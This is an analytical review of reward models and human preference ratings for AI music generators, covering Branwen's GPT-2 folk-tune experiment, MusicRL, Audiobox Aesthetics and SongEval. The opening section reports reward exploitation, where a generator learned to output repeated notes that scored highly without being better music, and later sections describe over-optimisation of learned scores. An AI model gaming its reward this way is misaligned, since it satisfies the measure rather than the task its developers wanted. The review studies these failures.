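Without the rule, the generator's scores could rise, and the tunes deteriorated. One called "Cream Pot" consists almost entirely of the note C. Others repeat a single bar until they reach the length limit. Branwen had expected a reward model to detect repetition easily, but the model failed to penalise it. This is reward exploitation, which has also occurred in later music systems.

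Branwen marked the new patterns as losers and trained again, but the next run usually collapsed into a slightly different pattern. A run could take a day and often produced only one new bad example. The reward model seems to have learned that the individual fragments were bad without learning that long exact repetition is bad in general.

The penalty for straying should have prevented some of this. The code measures the generator's KL divergence from the original model over a whole sample and adjusts the penalty to keep it near a target. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 6 for one of their tasks, with samples of 24 tokens. Branwen raised the target to 25, but for tunes of 256 tokens, so the allowance per token was smaller. Going back to a stricter penalty only changed the timing of the collapse, which came suddenly after a long steady period. The penalty probably failed because GPT-2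 tends to repeat itself anyway. After a dozen Cs, the original model also gives another C a high probability, so adding one barely increases the divergence.

Branwen stopped the last run at about 7,000 steps, shortly before the expected collapse, and compared its tunes with those of a generator without this training. The test was blind, in random order, with 20 seconds per tune. The trained generator won 93 of 210 comparisons (44%, although the account gives 46%). If the two generators were equally good, a result at least this far from an even split would occur about 11% of the time, so the test doesn't show that training made the tunes worse. It does rule out a large improvement, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 51%. Ziegler and colleagues had reported win rates of 86% and 88% over the original model on their two writing-style tasks.

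The trained generator also started from a model of both tune collections, while the other had learned from only one, and Branwen used different sampling settings for the two generators. Training could have improved a generator that started out worse than the other.

### Weighing the explanations

The most useful missing number is the reward model's accuracy on hand-rated pairs kept out of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists this measurement among the basic checks for any reward model. Branwen could have rated 200 such pairs, in which both tunes were playable, in about an hour, giving an accuracy estimate with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

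Accuracy near 50% would have meant the reward model was at fault. If accuracy had been clearly higher, the next step would have been to have the reward model pick the best of, for example, ten tunes from the untrained generator, and to test its picks blind against random ones. If its picks won, the score was usable for ordinary tunes and the problem was in the reinforcement learning. The collapse into repeated notes doesn't show which was at fault, because a reward model can rank ordinary tunes fairly well and still give high scores to strange ones that only an optimiser would find.

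Branwen's favoured explanation is that there were too few ratings. For OpenAI's writing-style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough, which is fewer than Branwen had, but each choice picked the best of four texts and so gave three winner–loser pairs. OpenAI also used a GPT-2 more than six times larger. When it tested a model of Branwen's size on simulated judgements of sentiment, the model needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as it did with direct access to the true score. Summaries took 60,000 human choices with the larger model. Zhu and colleagues' later scorer, however, needed fewer than 3,000 rated clips, with the help of a pretrained audio encoder. Training Branwen's reward model on 2,000, 4,000 and then all 7,429 hand ratings would have shown whether accuracy was still rising.

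Branwen also blames pairs with nothing in common. OpenAI's labellers chose between continuations of the same passage, so their choices had to depend on the parts that differed. Branwen compares this to a study of identical twins, which needs far fewer people than a study of strangers. However, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, comparing answers to different prompts gives more correct labels on average, because larger differences in quality make the better answer easier to spot. Similar pairs contain fewer irrelevant differences but lead to more mistaken choices, so the theory alone doesn't show which format would have worked better here. A shared opening would also have filled much of the ten seconds that Branwen listened to. A fair test would spend the same number of hours on each kind of pair and measure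 accuracy on the same unseen tunes.

**Poor settings** are harder to rule out. Branwen cut the number of samples per generator update from 512 to 18 to fit the available hardware and lowered the learning rate. He never searched systematically for better values, although a few hundred runs of the reward model would have been feasible. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduced OpenAI's learning curves on the writing-style tasks, so the method works with the original settings and eight large graphics cards. But the same team found training brittle on summaries, where rewards rose while the text got worse.

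The data format may also have made it harder for the reward model to learn that repetition is a fault. The code reads the score at the last token, and Branwen padded short tunes to 256 tokens by repeating one arbitrary character, so long runs of a repeated symbol followed good and bad tunes alike. Branwen doesn't discuss this possibility, but testing it by changing the filler and retraining would have taken about an hour.

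The easiest explanation to test was label imbalance. Every automatic label is flagged, so Branwen could have retrained the reward model on the hand ratings alone and compared the two versions on playable pairs. Higher accuracy without the automatic labels would have confirmed that the imbalance was part of the problem. But it can't be the whole explanation, because many of the automatic labels were meant to penalise repetition, and the model still rewarded it.

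A weak reward model is the best explanation for the record. The best-supported reasons for the weakness are the small network and the shortage of ratings, though the evidence for them is indirect because it comes mainly from OpenAI's experiments on text.

### How later systems changed the design

The experiment used a small language model from 2019, so its failure is weak evidence about what larger models can learn from one person's choices. Later designs also handle several of its problems differently.

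Liu and Tang's system gives a malformed tune a reward of zero before it checks anything musical, so no learned score has to model syntax. The rest of the reward comes from programs that check requested properties such as key, length and form, which have definite answers, unlike the question of whether a tune is any good. After training, a small language model fully satisfied about 80% of mixed requests, up from 16%.

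*SMART* (2025) also uses a learned score, but applies it to audio instead of text. Its generator writes notation, software renders the notation as audio, and a model trained on people's ratings of recordings scores the result. The reward model therefore no longer has to infer from text how a tune would sound. However, the target is now an average rating instead of one person's taste, and the paper admits that this treats a matter of individual taste as universal.

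The closest successor, *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues, 2026), returns to a single rater. A language model wrote ABC tunes, received a rater's rankings of them and tried again, 20 times. The raters were simulated, and each applied a fixed rule with perfect consistency, such as preferring melodies that rise. On average, the system closed 52% of the gap between its starting piece and a perfect score. Generating the same number of varied tunes without feedback and keeping the best closed 62%.

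When the model then predicted which of two unfamiliar pieces a rater would prefer, it was right 46% to 62% of the time, depending on the rule and the information it had. In one run it reached a perfect score for rising melodies, although it had written nothing about rising in its notes on the rater's taste. The system learned from only 20 short rankings and trained no reward model, so this test does not repeat Branwen's experiment. But even with raters who never disagreed, got tired or changed their minds, a high score didn't mean that the model had found out what they liked.

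## MusicRL: two questions put to raters and one open choice by users

Branwen's reward model learned from one person's ratings and a script. Four years later, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had 300,000 choices from members of the public. In *MusicRL*, they tuned a text-to-music generator on those choices, on narrower scores for sound quality and fit to the prompt, and on both in turn. They started from the same generator each time, so their results can be used to compare the kinds of judgement.

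MusicRL aims to generate music that matches its prompt, has no audible faults and is pleasant to listen to. The researchers built automatic scores for text match and sound quality, but relied on users' choices for pleasantness, or musicality, because they considered it too hard to capture with rules.

### The generator and the two designed rewards

The generator, MusicLM, produces music one token at a time, as a language model produces text. Some tokens represent the long-term structure of the piece and others the detail of the sound. MusicLM processes text prompts with MuLan, a model that places text and music in a shared embedding space, where a clip and a fitting description are close together. The researchers tuned only the part of MusicLM that produces the structure and coarser sound tokens. A separate model adds the fine detail.

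The reward for text match, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the cosine similarity between MuLan's embeddings of the prompt and the clip. MuLan was trained on 10-second clips and the generator produces 30 seconds, so the team scored three segments and averaged the scores.

According to the paper's abstract, selected raters helped with both rewards, but in the method section they help with only one. The other reward, for text match, came from MuLan, which had learned from music clips and loosely related text. Nobody rated text match to train this reward, and raters considered text match only later, when they compared the finished generators.

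For sound quality, three raters scored each of 5,000 clips, a mix of human-made music and MusicLM output, from 1 to 5, and a network learned to predict the average. Cideron and colleagues told the raters to judge only acoustic quality, so that musicality would not influence the scores, but they do not report checking whether the raters did so. The network may also have learned to tell human recordings from generated ones, which would predict the ratings well if the human recordings usually sounded cleaner.

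### What the users were asked

In May 2023 Google opened MusicLM to people who had signed up for AI Test Kitchen, its site for trying experimental models. Each prompt produced two 20-second clips, and the user could give one a trophy. The team kept only choices by users who had listened to both clips. The team gave users no instructions about what to listen for, because it wanted them to express their overall taste.

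Users still had some guidance. In Google's launch announcement, *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM*, Yim and Manickavasagam (2023) invited people to give a trophy to the track "that you like better". MakeUseOf told readers that the trophy was for the sample that best matched the prompt, while Android Authority wrote that it was for the version that sounded best. Two users with the same taste could have voted differently because they were answering different questions. Herremans and Roy later wrote that users judged overall quality, musical coherence and text adherence, but the MusicRL paper describes no such instruction.

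The reward model for user preference takes the prompt and the clip's audio tokens as input and learns from the votes with the Bradley–Terry loss. It is initialized with MusicLM's parameters. A version initialized with random parameters did no better than chance, even with 285,000 training pairs. The model initialized from MusicLM reached 60% pairwise accuracy on 15,000 held-out pairs.

Cideron and colleagues also judged 156 of the pairs and agreed with the users' choices 60% of the time. They attribute the low figure to the subjectivity of music and contrast it with agreement of 73% to 77% on text summaries. Subjectivity is probably only part of the reason. Both clips in a pair came from the same generator and the same prompt, so many pairs must have been close, and even listeners with the same taste will often disagree about close pairs. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval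 for the agreement rate is roughly 52% to 68%.

A model can beat the agreement between two listeners by always predicting the majority's choice, so the matching figures don't show that the model had learned everything it could. If every pair split users 72 to 28, two random users would agree about 60% of the time, but the majority's choice would match 72% of votes. If users all agreed on a fifth of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two random users would again agree 60% of the time, but no model could exceed 60% accuracy. Even if the team's taste was typical of users, the best possible accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 72%.

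### Three ways of tuning one generator

The training method is a version of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The generator writes a clip for a prompt, and the reward model scores it. A second network estimates the score that the generator would normally get. If the clip does better than that, training makes its tokens more likely, and if it does worse, less likely. The full objective is

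(1 − α) × (reward term) − α × (divergence from the starting model), with α = 0.001.

This training needs prompts but no recordings. MusicRL used the 300,000 prompts users had typed, captions from an existing music dataset, and about 4 million sentences a language model had written about popular songs.

MusicRL-R trains on the sum of the text and quality rewards, with the quality reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1. MusicRL-U trains on the user preference reward alone. MusicRL-RU starts from the finished MusicRL-R and continues with the user preference reward. This sequence worked better than training on all three rewards at once, probably, the researchers think, because the generator starts to over-optimise the user reward in fewer than 2,000 steps, while the other rewards need about 10,000.

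The team chose which version of each generator to keep by looking at the scores and listening to the music. They kept MusicRL-R after 10,000 steps, MusicRL-U after 2,000 and MusicRL-RU after another 1,000. The researchers' taste therefore influenced every variant, including MusicRL-R, which used no user data.

### The listening test

For the final comparison, the team wrote or collected 101 prompts in a wide range of genres and recruited raters with more than six years' experience of listening to varied music. A rater heard two clips from different generators for the same prompt and scored each from 1 to 5, taking into account how well it matched the prompt, its acoustic quality and its overall appeal. Three raters judged each pair of clips, which gave 303 judgements for each pair of generators. The clip with the higher score won, and win rates leave out ties, which made up 27% of all judgements.

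| Generator | Tuned on | Win rate against MusicLM | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | no reward | – | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | text match and sound quality | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | user preference | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | both, in sequence | 87% | 3.82 |

MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U won about equally often against each other. MusicRL-RU beat MusicRL-R in 66% of decided comparisons and MusicRL-U in 62%. Extra training time probably doesn't explain its advantage over MusicRL-R, because the team had trained MusicRL-R for 20,000 steps and preferred the version from halfway through. The user votes therefore seem to have added something that raters valued and the designed rewards didn't capture.

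The test doesn't show what that was, because raters combined three criteria into one number, and a win could come from cleaner sound, a closer match to the prompt or a better tune. MusicRL-R had also been trained on two of the three criteria, which may have given it an advantage over MusicRL-U.

The raters and the voters were also different people. Cideron and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest measuring improvement with users in future. The prompts differed too. About a third of the test prompts ask for singing, rapping or chanting, but 9to5Google (2023) reported that the public tool refused certain requests that included vocals, so much of the listening test covered music that the voters had probably seldom heard from the tool.

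Training on user preference raised the average user preference score from −1.5 to above 1.5. On a Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 3 means the tuned generator should beat the untuned one 95% of the time, but raters preferred it only 74% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the raters were not the users whose choices trained the score, and the score may have peaked in a later version than the one the raters heard. Still, a model that is correct on about 60% of ordinary pairs is unlikely to give reliable predictions for a generator trained to raise its scores.

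### Testing what the votes depend on

To find out what users paid attention to, the researchers removed information from the reward model and trained it again. They also tested how well the text and quality scores alone predicted the votes.

| Predictor of the users' choices | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward model with the prompt and 20 seconds of audio | 60% |
| Same model without the prompt | about the same |
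| Same model with 3 to 5 seconds of audio | 56% |
| Sound quality score | 53.3% |
| MuLan text match score | 51.6% |

MusicRL concludes from these results that text match was not a main influence on users' votes, that quality mattered somewhat more, and that the votes also reflect other musical qualities. This is plausible, but each test has a weakness.

The MuLan result is weak evidence of how much users care about the prompt. MusicLM already uses MuLan's embedding of the prompt to generate both clips, so both will usually match the prompt reasonably well by MuLan's measure. If a user asks for a string quartet and gets two string quartets, the choice has to depend on something else. The same user might firmly reject a techno clip, but a pair containing such a mismatch would be rare in this data. MuLan could also miss differences that users noticed, such as a wrong mood or a missing instrument.

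Removing the prompt is a more direct test, but it tests the reward model rather than the listeners. It shows that the model could predict the votes equally well from the audio alone. Users might still have cared how well the music matched the prompt, in ways the model failed to learn. Giving the full model the right clip with the wrong prompt would be a useful check. If the score didn't fall, the model would be ignoring the text, and its accuracy would not be evidence about whether users ignore it too.

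The quality score has the same problem as the MuLan score, since two clips from one generator will often have similar sound quality. But Ma and colleagues found that the production quality score from Tjandra and colleagues' model picked the winner in 67.5% of Music Arena votes, which compare clips from different generators. Some of this effect may be indirect, because a generator with cleaner sound may also write better music. Still, the comparison suggests that 53.3% is a poor guide to how much listeners care about quality in general.

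The test with shorter audio depends on sound quality staying fairly constant throughout a clip. If it does, a few seconds should be enough to judge quality, and the fall from 60% to 56% must come from losing something else, such as the development of the melody. But a fault can appear outside those few seconds, and a longer sample gives a more reliable estimate of quality. A few seconds also reveal the tempo, instruments and style, so the remaining accuracy does not reflect quality alone.

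Results from training provide better evidence that the user score reflects more than quality. When the team tuned MusicLM on the quality reward alone, the quality score rose from 3.5 to 4.6, but after 10,000 steps the user preference score began to fall. The two scores therefore respond to different things, at least in music that differs greatly from the original generator's output. The researchers describe this as over-optimisation, and training may have exploited the quality network without making the later clips sound better.

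Tuning on user preference also raised the quality score, from 3.5 to 4.0, while the MuLan score fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. Tuning on MuLan alone raised the quality score even more, to 4.1, although that reward has no direct connection with sound quality. A rise of this size may therefore be a side effect of tuning MusicLM on almost any sensible reward, rather than a sign that users reward clean sound.

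### What else the votes may contain

The tests do not establish the claim in the paper's introduction that user preferences "strongly correlate with musicality", because the study did not measure musicality separately. The researchers inferred its influence because the text and quality scores did not explain the votes, but several other influences would produce the same result.

The reward model predicts users' votes about seven points more accurately than the quality score does, so it must have learned some other preference about the audio that many users share. The 40% of votes that go against the model's prediction could reflect mistakes, personal taste and patterns that the model was too weak to learn.

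Genre taste could contribute to both. Using the same prompt for both clips removes much of the influence of taste, unless the prompt is vague. The paper's example is "upbeat workout music", which could produce a retro guitar solo or technopop. If most users prefer technopop, the reward model can learn to favour it, even without the prompt, but if users are evenly split, their choices look like noise. Repeating the analysis on prompts that name a specific style would show how much genre matters.

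Loudness is another possibility, because the paper does not describe matching the volume of the clips. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a later public comparison site where Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, brings tracks to a similar loudness before voters hear them.

Users may also have decided within the first few seconds. With only 3 to 5 seconds of audio, the reward model keeps six of its ten percentage points above chance. This fits early decisions, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a short excerpt usually represents the whole 20-second clip. The paper doesn't specify which seconds the researchers kept. If the first five seconds predicted votes much better than the last five, early decisions would be the more likely explanation. *Music Arena* (2025) describes a site that later began to collect more direct evidence. The site records when each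 user plays and pauses a clip, requires at least four seconds of listening to each, and invites voters to explain their choice.

Novelty is harder to study with these votes. A user may choose a clip because it differs from those they just heard, but the reward model scores each clip without information about earlier clips. The model could learn a general liking for unusual sounds, but not a user's boredom after several similar clips.

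The design comes closer to ruling out the clips' position on the screen than any of the other explanations for the model's accuracy. Both clips are random samples from the same generator, so neither position should regularly get better music, and the reward model's input doesn't include a clip's position. A habit of choosing the upper clip would make the votes noisier and the model less accurate, so it could explain some of the model's 40% error rate but not its accuracy.

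The voters were self-selected. TechRadar's *Google has just launched an AI music generator* describes a waiting list and a short survey about where applicants were from and why they wanted access. Everyone who joined was already curious about AI music, and the data leaves out users who never awarded a trophy. In their impact statement, Cideron and colleagues warn that a dominant group of users could push other musical styles aside. They don't break down the votes by country, age or taste, so the size of this effect is unknown.

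MusicRL describes the feedback as coming from hundreds of thousands of users, which would mean an average of one or two votes per user. If enough users voted at least twice, Halpern and colleagues' result suggests that grouping the votes by user might have shown how much of the disagreement came from differences in taste.

### What later studies confirmed and changed

Later datasets support the claim that listeners distinguish musicality from sound quality. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, crowd workers judged the two separately and often gave different answers for each. This is stronger evidence than MusicRL's because it doesn't depend on what a model failed to predict.

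The same study suggests that agreement was low among annotators as well as Google's users. The researchers collected three judgements on each of 126 sampled pairs and found a majority answer in 88% of cases for musicality and 76% for fidelity. Each annotator could choose either clip or a tie, and even three people answering at random, with ties as common as in the full dataset, would produce a majority about 80% of the time.

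Later evidence on the role of the prompt is mixed. Ma and colleagues trained models to predict musicality choices with and without the prompt. For text-only prompts, removing the prompt lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 67.2%, a difference of two pairs out of 125, which agrees with MusicRL. When the prompt also included a reference recording, removing the prompt lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points. What users ask for can evidently affect which clip they find more musical, though a short text may convey too little of their request to help a model. Ma and colleagues' regression of Music Arena votes also gave predicted musicality far more weight than predicted text match.

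Some later developers have avoided collecting votes. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) objects to the amount of human annotation that MusicRL needed and instead trains its generator with automatic scores for text match, audio quality and semantic consistency. This is closer to MusicRL-R than to MusicRL-U. In MusicRL's listening test, adding user votes to the designed rewards improved the music further, which gives some reason to doubt that automatic scores are enough.

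Herremans and Roy note that the preference data are still private, so nobody outside Google can check what those votes added. With the 300,000 pairs, other researchers could match the clips for loudness, separate vague prompts from specific ones, and measure how much of the reward model's accuracy remained.

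## Audiobox Aesthetics: splitting audio quality into four ratings

MusicRL's designers gave users no criterion for their votes, so they had to infer from the votes what users cared about. Tjandra and colleagues at Meta tried to define what listeners would judge before they listened. Audiobox Aesthetics replaced the single question about quality with four narrower ones and trained a model to predict the answers.

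Tjandra and colleagues objected to the single question about overall quality because it lets each rater decide what quality means. Their evidence comes from 500 music clips, 400 of them generated, and 500 clips of other sounds. Ten raters had scored these clips for overall quality in an earlier study. Tjandra and colleagues hired ten trained annotators to rate the same clips on the new axes, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of averages. This measures how closely the numbers follow a straight line, while a rank correlation compares only their order.

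| Correlation with overall quality | Production quality | Production complexity | Content enjoyment | Content usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Other sounds | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

In both sets, overall quality follows enjoyment more closely than it follows production quality, so people who rate "quality" seem to answer largely with how much they like the clip. But averages can't confirm the argument that different raters chose different criteria. Testing that would require comparing each rater's overall scores with the four axes separately. The argument is also weaker for music than for other sounds, because three of the four axes come close to the overall music score, so asking one vague question may have lost little information.

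### The four questions

Raters answered all four questions on one form, in the order below, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Axis | Guidance to raters |
|---|---|
| Production quality | Judge only technical matters: clarity, dynamics, balance of frequencies, placement of sounds in the stereo field, skill in recording and mixing |
| Production complexity | Judge how many components the audio has. A solo piano is simple; a symphony, or a podcast that mixes speech, music and effects, is complex |
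| Content enjoyment | Consider emotional impact, artistic skill and originality, but follow your own taste |
| Content usefulness | Imagine making popular, high-quality videos for YouTube or Instagram. How likely is it that you could use this clip? |

Complexity is a description, and a higher score isn't better, so *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* ranks music generators on the other three axes and lists complexity without a ranking. The usefulness question already includes quality. A rater who imagines making a video of "movie level quality" will reject a recording with audible hiss, however well the music would suit the scene.

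### Raters, clips and volume

The training set contains about 97,000 clips, or 500 hours of audio, split evenly between speech, music and other sounds. Three people rated each clip. Raters heard the three kinds of audio in mixed order, so that an 8 would mean the same for a song as for a sound effect. They also had dozens of example clips to show what deserved a high or low score.

The team's loudness matching removed differences in playback volume but not other properties of loud recordings. A heavily compressed track still sounds dense at the matched level, and raters can consider that when they judge dynamics. The matching controls only what the raters heard. The model preprocessing that Tjandra and colleagues describe does not include it, so unless the training files had already been matched, the model could still have learned to use loudness as a shortcut for predicting ratings.

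To qualify, raters had to score clips that experts had already labelled and reach a correlation above 0.7 with the experts on production quality and production complexity. At a correlation just above 0.7, a rater's scores account for about half of the variation in the experts' scores. The team left enjoyment and usefulness out of the test because it considered the other two axes more objective.

Raters therefore didn't have to share the experts' taste, but the screening may still have affected their enjoyment ratings. People who hear the same technical faults as experts may also mind them more, which would tie enjoyment to production quality more closely than it is for the general public. The example clips could also have narrowed the ratings, because they came with guidance on high and low scores for every axis, including enjoyment, even though the written instructions were to follow personal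 preference.

Descriptions of the raters also differ. Tjandra and colleagues describe 158 people with "diverse subjective opinions from the general public". *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has some of the same authors, describes the 158 as having audio-related backgrounds.

Raters' expertise could affect their scores. In *AudioEval*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had three experts and three non-experts rate each of 4,200 generated clips of general audio on the same four axes and on fit to the prompt. The non-experts gave higher scores for enjoyment and usefulness. Across individual clips, the two groups' average scores had correlations of 0.37 to 0.57, depending on the axis. Some of that disagreement must be noise, because each average rests on three ratings. The study also had only three experts in total.

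### How well the model predicts ratings of music

The model passes the audio through WavLM, an encoder originally developed for speech, and four small heads turn the embedding into four scores. It scores longer clips ten seconds at a time and averages the results, so it can't detect whether a theme from the opening returns a minute later.

Tjandra and colleagues tested Audiobox Aesthetics on 1,000 clips of human-made music, each rated by ten trained annotators. They compared the predictions for each axis with the human ratings on all four axes.

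| Predicted axis | Human production quality | Human complexity | Human enjoyment | Human usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production quality | 0.887 | −0.352 | 0.664 | 0.834 |
| Production complexity | −0.270 | 0.905 | 0.001 | −0.229 |
| Content enjoyment | 0.643 | −0.004 | 0.750 | 0.697 |
| Content usefulness | 0.852 | −0.322 | 0.685 | 0.835 |

The model predicts complexity and production quality best and enjoyment worst. On the 500 mostly generated music clips, the correlations fall to 0.587 for production quality, 0.710 for complexity, 0.661 for enjoyment and 0.558 for usefulness. Tjandra and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate on these clips because its training data contained no generated audio. In the AudioMOS Challenge, which tested predictions on generated speech, music and sound, most of the ten competing teams beat Meta's model, although most had trained on fewer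 than 3,000 labelled clips.

Differing tastes might partly explain why enjoyment is hard to predict, since they make even an average of ten ratings unstable. They can't fully explain it, because the model predicts enjoyment better than production quality on the mostly generated clips.

### Four qualities or fewer

The usefulness predictions correlate slightly more strongly with human ratings of production quality (0.852) than with ratings of usefulness (0.835). The production quality predictions correlate with usefulness ratings almost exactly as strongly as the usefulness predictions do. On the mostly generated clips, the usefulness predictions also correlate more strongly with production quality (0.594) than with usefulness (0.558). Tjandra and colleagues concede that another axis might replace usefulness for music and name complexity, but their own correlations suggest production quality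 instead.

These results also limit how different the human ratings can be. If one set of predictions has correlations a and b with two sets of ratings, the correlation between the ratings is at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.887 and b = 0.834, the correlation between human ratings of production quality and usefulness must be at least 0.49. If the model's errors on the two axes are unrelated, the correlation is about 0.74.

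Tjandra and colleagues nevertheless report that scores on different axes are usually not strongly correlated in their training data, and conclude that it was necessary to separate them. But each clip's score on an axis is the average of only three ratings, and random errors in such small samples weaken the correlations between axes, which can make two axes look more distinct than they are.

There is a stronger case for rating enjoyment separately, because the enjoyment predictions match the enjoyment ratings better (0.750) than the production quality predictions do (0.664). Among the piano recordings that *SMART* ran through the model, a John Cage sonata for prepared piano gets 7.75 for production quality but only 5.96 for enjoyment, while a Chopin waltz gets similar scores of 7.50 and 7.60.

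Listeners' choices separate the two less clearly. In *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the scores on MusicPrefs, in which crowd workers chose between clips separately for musicality and fidelity. The production quality score picked the chosen clip about equally often for fidelity (59.1% of pairs) and musicality (59.6%), although workers' choices on the two questions often differed and a production quality score should predict fidelity better. For musicality, the enjoyment score did less than a point better than production quality, at 60.4%, and usefulness did best, at 62.3%.

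*Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in the MusicEval ratings. The rank correlation with musical quality was 0.64 for both enjoyment and usefulness, 0.59 for production quality and 0.04 for complexity. Production quality matched Music Arena's votes for the better clip overall more closely than enjoyment did (0.40 versus 0.26).

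For music, the evidence supports one descriptive axis, complexity, and perhaps two kinds of quality. Production quality and usefulness are nearly the same measurement, while enjoyment overlaps with both but also captures something different. Which ratings overlap most may depend on the material, since Wang and colleagues found that enjoyment and usefulness were strongly associated in their general audio. Adding more axes doesn't necessarily help. SongEval, a later set of song ratings, has five that are nearly identical.

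### Halo effects and faults that occur together

One possible cause of the overlap is the halo effect, in which a favourable impression of one feature improves people's judgement of others. *Investigating Music Track Liking in the Halo of Album Covers* (2025) gives the example of buyers who judge a product more useful or reliable because they like its appearance. On Meta's form, the same person answers all four questions about a clip in a row. A rater who loves a song might overlook its muddy bass and give the production an 8, while one who finds the song dull might give the same mix a 6.

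But ratings can also be correlated because the qualities they measure tend to occur together. A poor generator may produce both distorted sound and aimless melodies. *A Diagnostic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Cover Songs* (2026) reports correlations between 0.51 and 0.80 among five separate ratings in a sample of 30, and interprets them as a sign that failures tend to occur together. One quality can also affect another directly, as when distortion spoils a listener's enjoyment.

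The low correlations for complexity don't rule out a halo effect, because liking a clip gives a rater no reason to call it either complex or simple. A better test would have one group rate only production quality and another rate only enjoyment. If, for example, the correlation were 0.7 when the same people gave both ratings and 0.5 when different people gave each, the 0.2 difference would come from the raters and the remaining 0.5 from the clips. Tjandra and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

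Averaging over many clips can make the overlap between ratings stronger. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of AI models that process audio, found that people's ratings of understanding and response quality correlated at 0.68 on individual samples but 0.99 when averaged by model. Something similar may affect music leaderboards. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* compares five generators, and the same one comes first for enjoyment, usefulness and production quality, while another comes last on all three. Because these ratings overlap, the results are weaker evidence than three independent wins would be.

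### What moves the scores

The model's four scores might not measure separate qualities, even if raters judged each one separately. *SMART* reports a production quality score of 6.74 for digital silence, slightly above the 6.71 for a real recording of a Mozart sonata. Silence has no hiss or distortion, and the model's training data probably included little or no silence. The model may therefore have learned to detect certain faults without learning what a good recording requires.

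*SMART* rendered the same ten pieces with five sets of sampled instruments, changing only the sound of the piano. The average production quality score varied by 0.56 points and the average enjoyment score by 1.26. This needn't be an error, since people may well enjoy a nicer piano more, but it means that a higher enjoyment score doesn't imply a better composition.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the human-made recordings in MusicCaps, a set of captioned clips, with and without those tagged "low quality", which make up about a fifth of the set. Leaving out the tagged clips raised average production quality from 6.93 to 6.98, usefulness from 6.69 to 6.75 and enjoyment from 6.21 to 6.25. The tag should matter most for production quality, but it had about the same small effect on all three scores. However, the people who wrote the tags may not have used them consistently.

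An attribute that none of the ratings names can affect several scores at once. Cyanite (2026), a music-search company, compared tracks with and without female lead vocals after balancing genre and language. The tracks with female vocals scored slightly to moderately higher for enjoyment, usefulness and production quality, but not for complexity. The cause could be the raters' preferences or production styles that tend to accompany female vocals.

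Mixing speech, music and sound gives a model another possible shortcut. Music usually has higher complexity ratings than speech, so a model can predict complexity fairly well just by recognising the type of audio. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Generative Audio Quality Assessment*, trained a different model on Meta's public ratings and penalised it for retaining information about each clip's source dataset. Its squared error for complexity on generated audio fell from 1.09 to 0.75. With randomly assigned dataset labels, the error fell only to 0.95, which suggests that reliance on source information caused part of the original error.

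### What the four scores are good for

The strongest argument for the design is that separate ratings can distinguish a clean but dull recording from a moving but noisy one, even if the ratings usually rise and fall together. A single score would hide that difference. Complexity is a clear success, because the model predicts it accurately and it doesn't simply duplicate the other axes. Averaging all four scores loses this benefit, because music then scores higher for having more components.

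Production quality is well suited to filtering training data. Tjandra and colleagues trained music generators on 18,000 hours of licensed recordings and had listeners compare the audio quality of the results. The generator trained only on the half of the recordings that scored higher for production quality had a net win rate (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) of 21% over the one trained on everything.

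Keeping all the recordings and adding each one's production quality score to its text prompt worked better. When the team then requested a score at the 75th percentile of the training data, the net win rate over the ordinary generator was 46% in one version and 41% in another. Requesting the 90th percentile gave only about 25%. An automatic measure of fit to the prompt stayed the same. These gains are in audio quality, the most objective of the three evaluative axes, and the listeners did not judge whether the compositions had improved.

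### Whose enjoyment?

Raters answer the enjoyment question according to personal taste, but the model learns to predict an average. If half of all listeners would rate a clip 9 and the other half 3, it gets about 6, the same score as music that everyone finds mildly pleasant. A more precise question doesn't solve this, because the raters already understood the original question and like different things.

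Wilson and Fazenda note in *Relationship between hedonic preference and audio quality* that preference in music depends strongly on how well people know it, and that preference and quality can overlap considerably when the music is unfamiliar. Raters who hear short clips of unknown songs may therefore base their enjoyment ratings on production quality. Newly generated music is unfamiliar at first, so these ratings may predict people's first impressions of it better than whether they will want to hear it again.

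Wang and colleagues predict a full distribution of ratings for experts and another for non-experts, which preserves more of the disagreement. These distributions would distinguish the divisive clip from the mildly pleasant one, but they wouldn't show which listeners would love the divisive one.

Meta's own data might be enough to model the tastes of individual raters or to find groups who enjoy the same things. It has three ratings for each of 97,000 clips, so the 158 raters must have judged about 1,800 clips each on average, including about 600 of music. But *CoTTAGE* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta has not released the training ratings. Meta's public model gives every listener the same enjoyment score.

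## SongEval: five expert ratings and a preference for pop

Audiobox Aesthetics scores long recordings only ten seconds at a time. *SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of whole songs from trained musicians, and released both the ratings and a scorer trained on them. Other researchers soon adopted the scorer. *MuseCritic*, for example, uses SongEval scores as evidence that further training improved a song generator.

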